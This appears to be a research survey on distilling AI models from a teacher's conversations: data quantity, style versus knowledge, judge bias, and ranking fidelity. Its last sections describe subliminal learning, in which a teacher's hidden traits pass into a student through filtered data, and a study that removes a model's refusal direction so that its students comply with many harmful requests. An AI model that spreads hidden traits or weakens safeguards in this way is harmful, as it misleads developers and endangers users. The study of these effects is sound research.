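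All 1,000 training examples had a single question and a single answer, and the model struggled with longer exchanges. In ten test conversations, 15 of its 42 replies failed to do what the user asked. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, ten of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained it. After that, 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share they considered excellent rose from 45 to 76 per cent. Ten conversations is a small test, but the improvement is large, so a few dozen dialogues may well be enough to teach a student model to treat a follow-up such as "Too long" as an instruction about its last reply.

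### Examples from an assistant, or in its style

LIMA can't show how many of an assistant's own replies a student needs, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer in *AlpaGasus*. They started with Alpaca's 52,002 examples, whose replies came from one tuned assistant, text-davinci-003. They asked another, ChatGPT, to score each reply for accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Three people then compared 13-billion-parameter students on 160 prompts. The student trained on the selected examples won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times against the one trained on all 52,002.

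Among the high-scoring replies, more data helped, although this result is often taken as proof that less data is better. Students trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of these replies did worse than the one trained on all 9,229, and it took about 6,000 to match the full Alpaca set. The selection's gain over the full set came from removing bad replies. Students trained on the full set still scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, by 40.9 to 38.8 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter students and 47.9 to 46.1 for the larger ones. On three other benchmarks, students trained on the selection were ahead by less than a point.

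In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a cruder rule, training models on the 1,000 examples with the longest replies from standard datasets. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 rated the resulting models above those trained on the LIMA and AlpaGasus selections. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more to learn, but the judges' known bias toward longer replies could also explain part of the result.

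Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, dispensed with training. Their method, URIAL, puts three examples and some general instructions in front of the user's request, 1,011 tokens in total. People wrote the examples but copied an assistant's habits. Having noticed that ChatGPT often answers in lists, Lin and colleagues wrote replies that restate the question, go through numbered points and end with a friendly summary. One of the three deals with a request for help in torturing a friend. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety:

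| Base model | Without examples | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With plainly written examples and no instructions, the smallest model scored only 3.18, so style and the instructions accounted for much of the improvement. In later tests reported in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), URIAL came close to the official tuned models on the first turn of MT-Bench but matched them only for Mistral and the larger Llama 2, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It was significantly worse on the second turn, possibly because its prompt contains no multi-turn dialogue. LIMA had the same weakness before Zhou and colleagues added the 30 dialogues.

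### How much does tuning change?

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of the hypothesis. They took replies from the chat version of Llama 2 and checked, at each position, which token the base model would have chosen after the same text. The two models agreed on 77.7 per cent of tokens, and 92.2 per cent were among the base model's top three choices. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "sorry" and "Remember", and the differences were greatest near the start of a reply. The models usually agreed on facts, such as the name of a dog breed.

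This count makes tuning look more superficial than it is, because the base model is always given what the chat model has written so far. Once a reply begins "However, this depends on", the base model can easily continue with "local law", though it might never have produced a sentence about local law on its own.

A single token can also decide whether a reply is right. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of the Llama 2 base models, which turns internal representations into token probabilities, to match the chat versions' probabilities. This can change a model's choice of words but not the earlier processing. It recovered all of the chat versions' improvement over the base models on tests of safety and toxicity, an average of 78 per cent of it on truthfulness, and 58 per cent on school mathematics.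 In one example about the price of pastries, the retrained model set out the steps much as the chat version did but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. A count of changed tokens would give that wrong digit no more weight than a changed word such as "However".

### What keeps improving

The main case against the hypothesis comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, following instructions, or questions that require several facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

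P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Every doubling of the data then multiplies accuracy by the same factor, with no levelling off at 1,000. The formula has to fail at some point, since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, but it held over the range they tested.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes had almost stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling with more data. This fits the half of the hypothesis that style is quick to learn. They also claim that tuning helps models take in new knowledge, but they based this on a narrower test with 100 news events. A model already tuned on multi-step questions was better than its base model at learning and using facts about those events.

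An evaluation that measures style would miss the slower improvement. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4 per cent of cases and the mathematics copy in 0.24 per cent. On questions requiring several facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained for that task, which was also the more accurate one.

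*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that four model judges' scores for style had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores. This is less of a concern for LIMA's comparisons with other assistants because people judged them, although style can impress people too. But the flat curve for quantity, the result for long replies and URIAL's scores all depended mainly on model judges.

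### How much information does tuning add?

Part of the dispute is about what the hypothesis means. A defender can reply that the ability to solve the mathematics problems was in the base model all along and merely took more examples to bring out. To settle what would count as superficial, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the question of how many examples are needed with one about information. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

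C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P_θ on T ≥ δ },

where P is a program that can use the model. It might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changed weights. Examples take little space, because the model can predict most of their text and the program only has to store the rest. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every figure is an upper limit.

The programs can be very short. On grade-school mathematics problems, the base models answered between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent correctly. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. About 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and the largest programs did not do much better. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, accuracy kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, then levelled off at 58.4 per cent. The version tuned by its developers reached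 82.8 per cent with hardly any further adaptation. This may be partly because the developers' training data included the training problems for this test, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

A model can reach most of the performance with few conversations, as the hypothesis predicts, but SmolLM3 reached its best performance only with full-scale tuning.

A short program can also take a lot of data to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the data and effort spent finding it. Chen, Li and colleagues had to grade 52,002 replies to select their 9,229, and Zhou and colleagues used 50 extra prompts to choose which stage of LIMA's training to keep. A developer looking for the best three examples for a prompt may have to try many others. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mainly tested mathematics, translation and instructions where a program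 can check whether the model complied, so their results don't measure how much information a model needs to learn when people want a warning and when they find it tiresome.

### Learning to refuse

Refusals illustrate how much a model trained on a small collection depends on which examples it contains. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contain a full or partial refusal. The trained model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. For example, when asked what to slip to a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to dose it.

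Chen, Perin and colleagues tested the same data on Llama 2, scoring the harmfulness of replies to harmful requests (lower is better). The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 3.84 and the chat version 1.00. URIAL lowered the base model's score to 1.29, while fine-tuning on LIMA's examples raised it to 4.63. The LIMA data had probably made the model better at answering questions in general, including harmful ones. URIAL may have done better because harmful requests make up a larger share of its examples (one of three), and its instructions also cover when to refuse.

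A collection of 1,000 examples can do a lot when all of it is devoted to safety. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 examples in which a model reasons about a request according to written safety policies, using GPT-4o to score the candidates. They then fine-tuned reasoning models of the DeepSeek-R1 type, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Safety improved by an average of 40 per cent across four benchmarks, while performance on reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1 per cent. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) also used 1,000 examples, to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as a safety classifier that ranked second in most of the languages tested. But a classifier only labels requests and doesn't have to decide how to answer them, as an assistant does.

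The side effects can be much larger with other data. *Safety Tax* (2025) compares two safety datasets for reasoning models. Training on direct refusals restored safety better but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the other dataset.

### What a thousand conversations leave out

Every reply in a collection has a format and a tone, so 100 conversations give a student 100 examples of both. If the collection includes some plainly harmful requests, a few hundred examples can also teach it to refuse those. Rare behaviour takes more conversations to capture. Suppose an assistant does something in 1 of 500 conversations, such as warning a tenant that he is about to miss a legal deadline. A random set of 1,000 conversations will contain two instances on average, but there is a 14 per cent chance that it contains none and a 41 per cent chance that it contains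 at most one. A developer would need about 1,500 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one.

Trade-offs need far more conversations, because they are matters of degree. Suppose the teacher puts the deadline first in 60 per cent of these cases, and the developer wants to tell this apart from 50 per cent. With 100 relevant cases, the estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points, which is barely good enough. At a rate of 1 relevant case per 500 conversations, collecting 100 cases takes 50,000 conversations. A collection as large as Vicuna's would contain about 140.

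Combinations of ordinary wishes can be just as rare. If 1 user in 20 wants a very short reply and 1 in 20 asks something that calls for legal caution, and the two are unrelated, both apply in 1 conversation in 400. A thousand conversations would contain two or three examples of how the teacher reconciles them for the student to learn from.

A developer can choose examples deliberately, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 13 refusals, but has to know in advance which cases matter. If 1,000 examples are divided equally among 100 rare behaviours, each gets ten, and none are left for ordinary questions. The student will still answer in cases missing from the collection, often sensibly. Askell and colleagues' models, for instance, declined harmful requests without having been shown a refusal. In such cases, the student's answer depends on the base model and the other examples, so it may differ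 from the one the teacher's raters preferred.

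## How closely does the student match its teacher?

A student can copy its teacher's style without acquiring its knowledge, and it can have both and still rank replies differently. If a tenant asks both models how long a landlord has to return a deposit, the student may match the teacher's five courteous paragraphs but get the deadline wrong. Even if it gets the deadline right, it may favour a different reply from the teacher when comparing two others, one with a warning about local law and one without.

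Researchers measure fidelity in style by comparing the length, layout and wording of the two models' replies, or by training a classifier to tell the replies apart. To measure fidelity in knowledge, they give both models tests with known answers, such as exam questions or programming problems. To measure fidelity in ranking, they can give both models the same pairs of replies and count how often the models choose the same one as better. They can infer a model's choice from the probabilities it gives the replies or from its implicit reward, or they can ask it to choose. Many studies instead compare the student's choices with people's, which shows whether the student ranks replies well but not whether it ranks them as its teacher does.

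Equal scores on one test don't guarantee a match on anything else. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, writes the problem as

m(S) ≈ m(T) while Δ_c(T, S) ≫ 0,

where m is the score on the main test, S and T are the student and the teacher, and Δ_c is the difference between them in some other ability c, such as knowing when not to answer. Wang cites tests of distilled programming models that uncovered behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 per cent which accuracy scores had missed.

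### Telling the copy from the original

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, turns observable similarity into a guessing game. A hidden coin toss decides whether the teacher or the student answers, and a judge reads the answers and guesses which model wrote them. The judge's advantage is

|P(correct guess) − 1/2|,

which is 0 for a judge who can only guess and 0.5 for one who is always right. A low advantage applies only to the prompts and judges in the test, since a better judge might still find a difference.

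Hasan trained a Qwen 2.5 student with 0.5 billion parameters on 4,000 replies from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, and did the same with two Llama 3.2 models. On 1,000 new prompts, training raised the similarity in meaning between the student's and teacher's replies from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen pair and from 0.814 to 0.874 for the Llama pair, where 1 is identical. A small classifier called DistilBERT correctly distinguished the Qwen student from its teacher 78 per cent of the time before training and 60 per cent afterwards. For the trained Llama student, DistilBERT was right 54.5 per cent of the time, and another classifier, RoBERTa, did no better than chance. Both students began with an advantage because they were already tuned assistants from their teacher's model family.

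Students of different teachers remain easy to tell apart. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained students on replies from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. A classifier given only the students' replies identified the right teacher 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

### The False Promise study

In May 2023, several developers were claiming that their open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that claim on knowledge as well as style in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text. The full collection had about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a dataset that compares ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges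 with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers.

About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best student's replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming questions and non-English prompts because crowdworkers couldn't reliably judge the answers.

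On benchmarks, however, the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. The benchmarks included MMLU's exam questions, programming problems and Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on more conversations didn't raise these scores, and the crowdworkers' ratings stopped rising early as the training data grew. Both the ratings and the benchmark scores rose when Gudibande and colleagues used a larger base model.

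The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), adds tests on school mathematics, where training on the conversations didn't help either, and on news summaries. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions and, for the summaries, a score for how many words they share with a reference summary. The narrow training data was either 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated or ChatGPT's summaries of online posts.

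| Model | Training data | Natural Questions, % | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | Conversations | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | Narrow task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | Conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | Narrow task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Training on the narrow task closed 64 per cent of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions, but only 36 per cent of the smaller model's. On summaries, ordinary conversations helped the smaller model almost as much as the narrow data did. The sharp contrast between narrow and broad imitation therefore applies mainly to factual questions. Even there, training on conversations may have lowered scores partly because of format, since a model that has learned to write paragraphs can lose marks on a test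 that accepts only an exact answer of a few words. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks.

The researchers explained the crowdworkers' verdict by comparing the style of the students' replies with ChatGPT's. They also compared two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt to see how close a match could be.

| Match with ChatGPT's reply | LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second reply |
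|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Also adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Trained on the full collection, the student used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. In one example, the two models are asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both write an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the student's answer is entirely wrong, while ChatGPT's is mostly correct.

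The students also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model to write offensive text, an automatic scorer rated their replies less toxic than the base model's, and toxicity fell further as the training data grew. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the student learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to do this, so the result is evidence that a student can learn an intended preference from conversations alone.

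The preprint calls imitation "a false promise". The milder conference version says imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic replies. It adds that a developer with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's persona without paying for annotation. The study is therefore fairly encouraging for developers who want only the teacher's manner and caution, but discouraging for those who hope to extract its knowledge from conversations.

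### Why knowledge lags behind style

A student can learn style from little text because the same habits recur in reply after reply. Twenty million tokens were enough for the LLaMA student to learn ChatGPT's authoritative tone. Each fact appears much less often. If one conversation mentions the deadline for returning a deposit, the others probably never repeat it. Gudibande and colleagues read 50 ShareGPT requests and found that only 16 per cent were general questions, while 31 per cent asked the assistant to write something. They also estimate that imitation data amounts to about a thousandth of the text used to train a base model.

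The result for narrow training fits this explanation. Six thousand questions can cover only a small share of the facts in a general knowledge test, so LLaMA's improvement from 20 to 27 per cent probably came mostly from learning to retrieve facts it already had and to state them briefly. Gudibande and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract its own knowledge.

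Training a student on answers it doesn't know can also teach it to make things up. Suppose the teacher knows the deadline and writes "21 days", while the student's base model assigns equal probability to ten numbers. If the student always names a number, it gives the right one a probability of 0.1, and its loss on that word is −log 0.1 = 2.30. If it instead admits ignorance half the time, the probability of the right number falls to 0.05 and the loss rises to 3.00. SFT therefore penalises admitting ignorance even though the student can't tell which number is right. With enough repetition, the student could memorise this deadline, but only the habit of naming a number carries over to other questions. Asked about a different country, it would again name a number and be wrong nine times out of ten.

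Gudibande and colleagues draw this argument from others' earlier work and don't test it separately. The fall in accuracy they found on Natural Questions is consistent with it, but the change in answer format could produce a similar fall. As they point out, the argument implies that a developer may want to avoid imitating a better model, because its replies contain more claims that the student lacks the knowledge to support. Conversely, if the teacher admits ignorance of something the student knows, SFT trains the student to withhold a correct answer.

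A saved reply also doesn't show how likely the teacher was to give it. "21 days" looks the same whether the teacher would give that answer 60 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. A student trained on thousands of such conversations might learn how often the teacher's answers vary in general, but not that they vary on this question.

Developers often sample the teacher's replies at a low temperature, which favours the most probable words and so captures less of the teacher's range of answers. Hasan collected replies this way. At a temperature of 0.2, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 88–12, so even a very large collection would make the teacher look more certain than it is. Wang's list of what a student can lose while keeping its test score includes the teacher's alternative answers, its confidence and its ability to abstain.

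Access to the teacher's probabilities wouldn't guarantee a perfect copy either. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures how often student and teacher rank the same answer first, in general distillation experiments rather than on conversations. Students that agreed with the teacher more often also gained more from distillation, but agreement never reached 100 per cent.

### What stronger base models have changed

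The False Promise results come from small base models from 2019 and 2023 trained with plain SFT. Gudibande and colleagues expected better base models to help far more than extra imitation data, and later work supports this. For example, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only a few hundred bytes to get Olmo 3 to solve most of a set of school mathematics problems. A student built on that base model needs its teacher's conversations only to elicit arithmetic the base model can already do.

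Rufus-Air's training set also has about a hundred times as many examples as the one Gudibande and colleagues used, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that mathematics scores kept rising with the number of worked examples. Developers also do more than imitate. Gudibande and colleagues tried only SFT and noted that using the teacher for preference training might work better. In Zephyr's case, adding preference training did improve on SFT alone. The claim that imitation leaves benchmark scores unchanged is no longer a safe generalisation.

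The distinction between style and knowledge has held up better. Raghavendra and colleagues found that even a Llama 3 model solved far fewer mathematics problems when trained on LIMA's varied examples than when trained on mathematics. General conversations still teach little about subjects they rarely cover. The risk of invention may have shrunk, since a better base model has already learned more of the facts its teacher uses, but the loss function still rewards guessing over admitting ignorance whenever the teacher's answer sounds confident. Someone would have to repeat the original experiment on current base models to find out how much of the gap in factual knowledge remains.

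### How measurement flatters copies

A student that learns its teacher's layout also learns something many raters reward. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert prints two replies to the same question from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, one from before preference tuning and one from after. The first is four plain paragraphs, and the second arranges much the same information in three lists with 13 items in total. Lambert explains that people who judge replies quickly tend to find long ones more thorough and trustworthy. He also argues that style is part of what makes a text useful, so preferring a well-organised answer isn't always a mistake.

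Layout becomes a problem when raters mistake it for accuracy, as the crowdworkers in the False Promise study apparently did. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern, though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more. Lambert recalls papers from 2023 and 2024 that claimed scores near or above GPT-4's for much smaller models, which people then found disappointing in general use. AlpacaEval and WildBench now correct their scores for length. A widely used prompt for AI judges, which Lambert reproduces in his book, includes an instruction to ignore the length of the replies.

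Correcting for length doesn't remove a judge's preference for models trained on its own text, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. They had each of their three teachers answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of answers, and let the teachers judge the students against each other. If a student wins a share a of comparisons when its own teacher judges and a share b when the other student's teacher does, their leakage score reduces to

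(a − b) / (a + b),

averaged over the two students. Win rates of 60 and 40 per cent give a score of 20 per cent. The table shows the averages over two benchmarks.

| Student's base model | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 23.6% | −0.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 27.9% | 1.7% | 21.9% |

A score of 23.6 per cent means that a student's own teacher gives it about 1.6 times the win rate that the other teacher does. For Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was still 18.4 per cent on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. But all the large scores involve Gemini. When GPT-4o was paired with Llama, they showed almost no bias towards their own students. Li and colleagues call the problem pervasive, but a result from two of three pairs doesn't support so strong a claim.

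The bias depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher. With Mistral students, it was 8.9 per cent when the judge was another model from the teacher's series and 2.8 per cent when the judge came from a different series from the same company. It also depended on the training method. The bias was 23.6 per cent after SFT on the teacher's replies, 5.2 per cent after DPO on the teacher's judgements, and −2.7 per cent when the prompt contained four of the teacher's replies. The smallest students showed the most bias, perhaps because they learn little beyond recurring features such as format.

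Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' replies to remove their style while keeping the meaning. This cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and removing formatting instead cut it to 9.8. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered it only from 18.8 to about 14.5. The judges could identify their students' replies no better than chance, so the bias didn't depend on recognising them.

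A judge can have a high leakage score without being wrong. If Gemini prefers concise answers and writes them, its student will write them too, and Gemini will usually like the result. The score would then be evidence that some of the teacher's preferences had reached the student. To show an error, researchers need an independent verdict. Li and colleagues therefore used pairs of replies that people had already judged, with one reply in each pair from a student of GPT-4 such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. With a prompt meant to counter the bias, the gap was 18.3 points, but calibrating the judge's scores on separate data reduced it to 7.3.

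The effect on public rankings looks smaller. The three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. Still, when a student is trained on an assistant's conversations, a good score from that assistant is weak evidence that people would also rate the student well.

### Does the student rank replies as its teacher does?

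Researchers have rarely tested directly how closely a student matches its teacher. Most of the relevant evidence compares models with people, and it shows that a model can write replies people like while giving higher probability to replies they dislike.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the human-preferred reply in a pair than to the rejected one. Vicuna, trained on ChatGPT's conversations, was among the models that scored poorly on most of the datasets. Zephyr, which learned from GPT-4's judgements, ranked 42 per cent of the pairs correctly in one test, where guessing would give 50. Preferred replies are often longer, and each extra word lowers a reply's total probability. When replies were compared by average probability per token instead, Zephyr reached 54 per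 cent.

Distillation didn't necessarily lose the teachers' ranking ability, because the teachers could rank as poorly as Vicuna and Zephyr do. The chat version of Llama 2, which Meta tuned directly on human comparisons, scored 40 and 53 per cent on the same test, although Chen and colleagues calculate that perfect training would typically have brought both models to 97 per cent or more.

This is partly because of how DPO works. Suppose the rejected reply starts out 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one, and training cuts that ratio to 10. With a β of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the rejected reply is still more probable. Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom reverses an ordering that the reference model has wrong. SFT on the preferred replies alone didn't raise accuracy significantly either, since it gives the model no information about the rejected ones.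 Early in preference tuning, ranking accuracy rose with the win rate of the model's own replies, but the two moved in opposite directions once the model had moved far from the reference.

In the DPO example, the implicit reward would pick the right reply, because it measures the change in probability. *RewardBench* (2024) uses this score to test DPO models on pairs with a known better reply. The results are discouraging for students trained on conversations, since Zeng and colleagues' SPIN student chose the better reply less than half the time. High scores on *RewardBench* also need some caution, because models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor with new human prompts.

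A separate scorer trained on a tuned model's text can do better, but it is better at sorting replies into good and bad than at ranking them. In Joselowitz and colleagues' small demonstration with adjectives, the scorer recognised over 90 per cent of the harmless sentences, but its ranking correlated only 0.40 with the true one.

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) comes closest to comparing a student directly with its teacher. It describes a test in which both models score the same saved answers by probability, and counts how often the student's highest-scoring answer is among the teacher's highest-scoring ones. But the answers are to mathematics and programming problems, and the students are base models that haven't yet learned from the teacher. The test therefore measures agreement before distillation and can't show how much distillation increases it.

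Other researchers make the ranking itself the training target. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) converts the teacher's rewards for several replies into a probability for each possible order, then trains the student to match these probabilities. Three replies have six possible orders, so the student can learn both which order the teacher favours and how strongly. A saved conversation has only one reply per prompt, so it provides no ranking to learn from.

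A developer could measure how closely an ordinary student matches its teacher without access to the teacher's probabilities. The developer would have the closed assistant and the student choose between the same pairs of new replies, testing the student both before and after it is trained on the conversations. The earlier test is needed because two models trained on much of the same web text will agree on many pairs anyway. Human choices on the same pairs would show whether any added agreement reflects what people prefer or only the teacher's own tendencies.

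## Which unintended traits pass from teacher to student?

A reply reflects its author's dispositions even when it's about something unrelated. The warning about local law in the tenant's conversation is openly cautious, and a student can copy it directly. But a cautious assistant may also word a chemistry explanation slightly differently from a reckless one, and training on thousands of these explanations can make a student more cautious or more reckless. A developer who checks the data for harmful content won't notice this influence, because the explanations are correct and only discuss chemistry.

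### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues described an extreme case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the experiment, as Feng, Springer and colleagues explain in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a researcher gives the teacher a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and asks it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on. A filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, learns through SFT to reproduce the remaining lists. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal, and it brings up owls when asked for a short story.

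The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues used about 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat only 3 per cent of the time. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that needs less computing power, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. With the smallest possible correction, the student named the cat 87 per cent of the time. Adding more lists strengthened the effect, but repeating the same ones did not. Feng and colleagues suspect that constraining the student favours simple changes to the model, and a general liking for cats may be simpler than thousands of separate number patterns.

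In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested four open models by giving the teacher a hidden instruction. Only Qwen2.5-7B picked up the teacher's favourite animal to a meaningful degree, and no model picked up whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans". When Morgulis and Hewitt replaced the instruction with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the teacher's internal activations, both kinds of trait transferred in all four models, although the students still gave the statements a low probability.

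### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical argument, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise: if teacher and student begin with the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights have changed by a small amount Δ since the two models were identical. On any input, its output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

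Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, so the expression is no longer a square and the overlap can be positive or negative.

The argument covers only small changes and a single small step, and it doesn't show how much of the movement affects the student's opinion of owls. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, whereas in the owl experiment an instruction changed its behaviour. Morgulis and Hewitt review other researchers' explanations that do cover this case. Schrodi and colleagues point to divergence tokens, positions where several continuations are about equally likely and the teacher's bias influences which one it picks. Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction acts much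 like a steering vector, which fine-tuning then builds into the student.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent initial weights. Tang and colleagues found some, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They trained many students on number lists, measured the probability that each student named the animal its teacher favored, and compared it with that of a control trained on lists from an unbiased teacher.

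| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has more such runs than chance would produce, so the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared starting point. But without one, the effect is usually tiny, and the strongest cross-model results with Pythia often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

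The signal also takes different forms in different models. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing each number at random, matching the frequencies of the biased teacher's first numbers. These lists retained 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher with a hidden liking for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes every answer that mentions the country. Students from other families trained on the remaining answers still acquire the liking. Later researchers found that people and AI judges could often identify the liking by reading the filtered answers, so some of these "hidden" traits may just be easy to overlook.

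### How much of a weakened refusal habit transfers

The process that passes on a harmless trait, such as a favourite animal, can also weaken a student's refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this weakening transfers in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They found the direction in a model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, then subtracted it at five strengths to make the model refuse less. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the altered model's answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a control student on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts.

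They tested all the models on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and calculated

τ = (S_altered − S_control) / (T_altered − T_original),

where S and T are the percentages of requests that the students and teachers complied with. A τ of 0 means that none of the teacher's change reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did. At the greatest strength, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher went from complying with 4 per cent of requests to 92 per cent. Its student complied with 60 per cent and the control with 6 per cent, so τ is 54/88, or 0.61.

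The Llama 2 student was more resistant, complying with only 5 per cent of requests when its teacher complied with 45 per cent. At the two highest strengths, the teacher complied with 94 and 97 per cent of requests, and τ reached 0.25 and 0.32 respectively.

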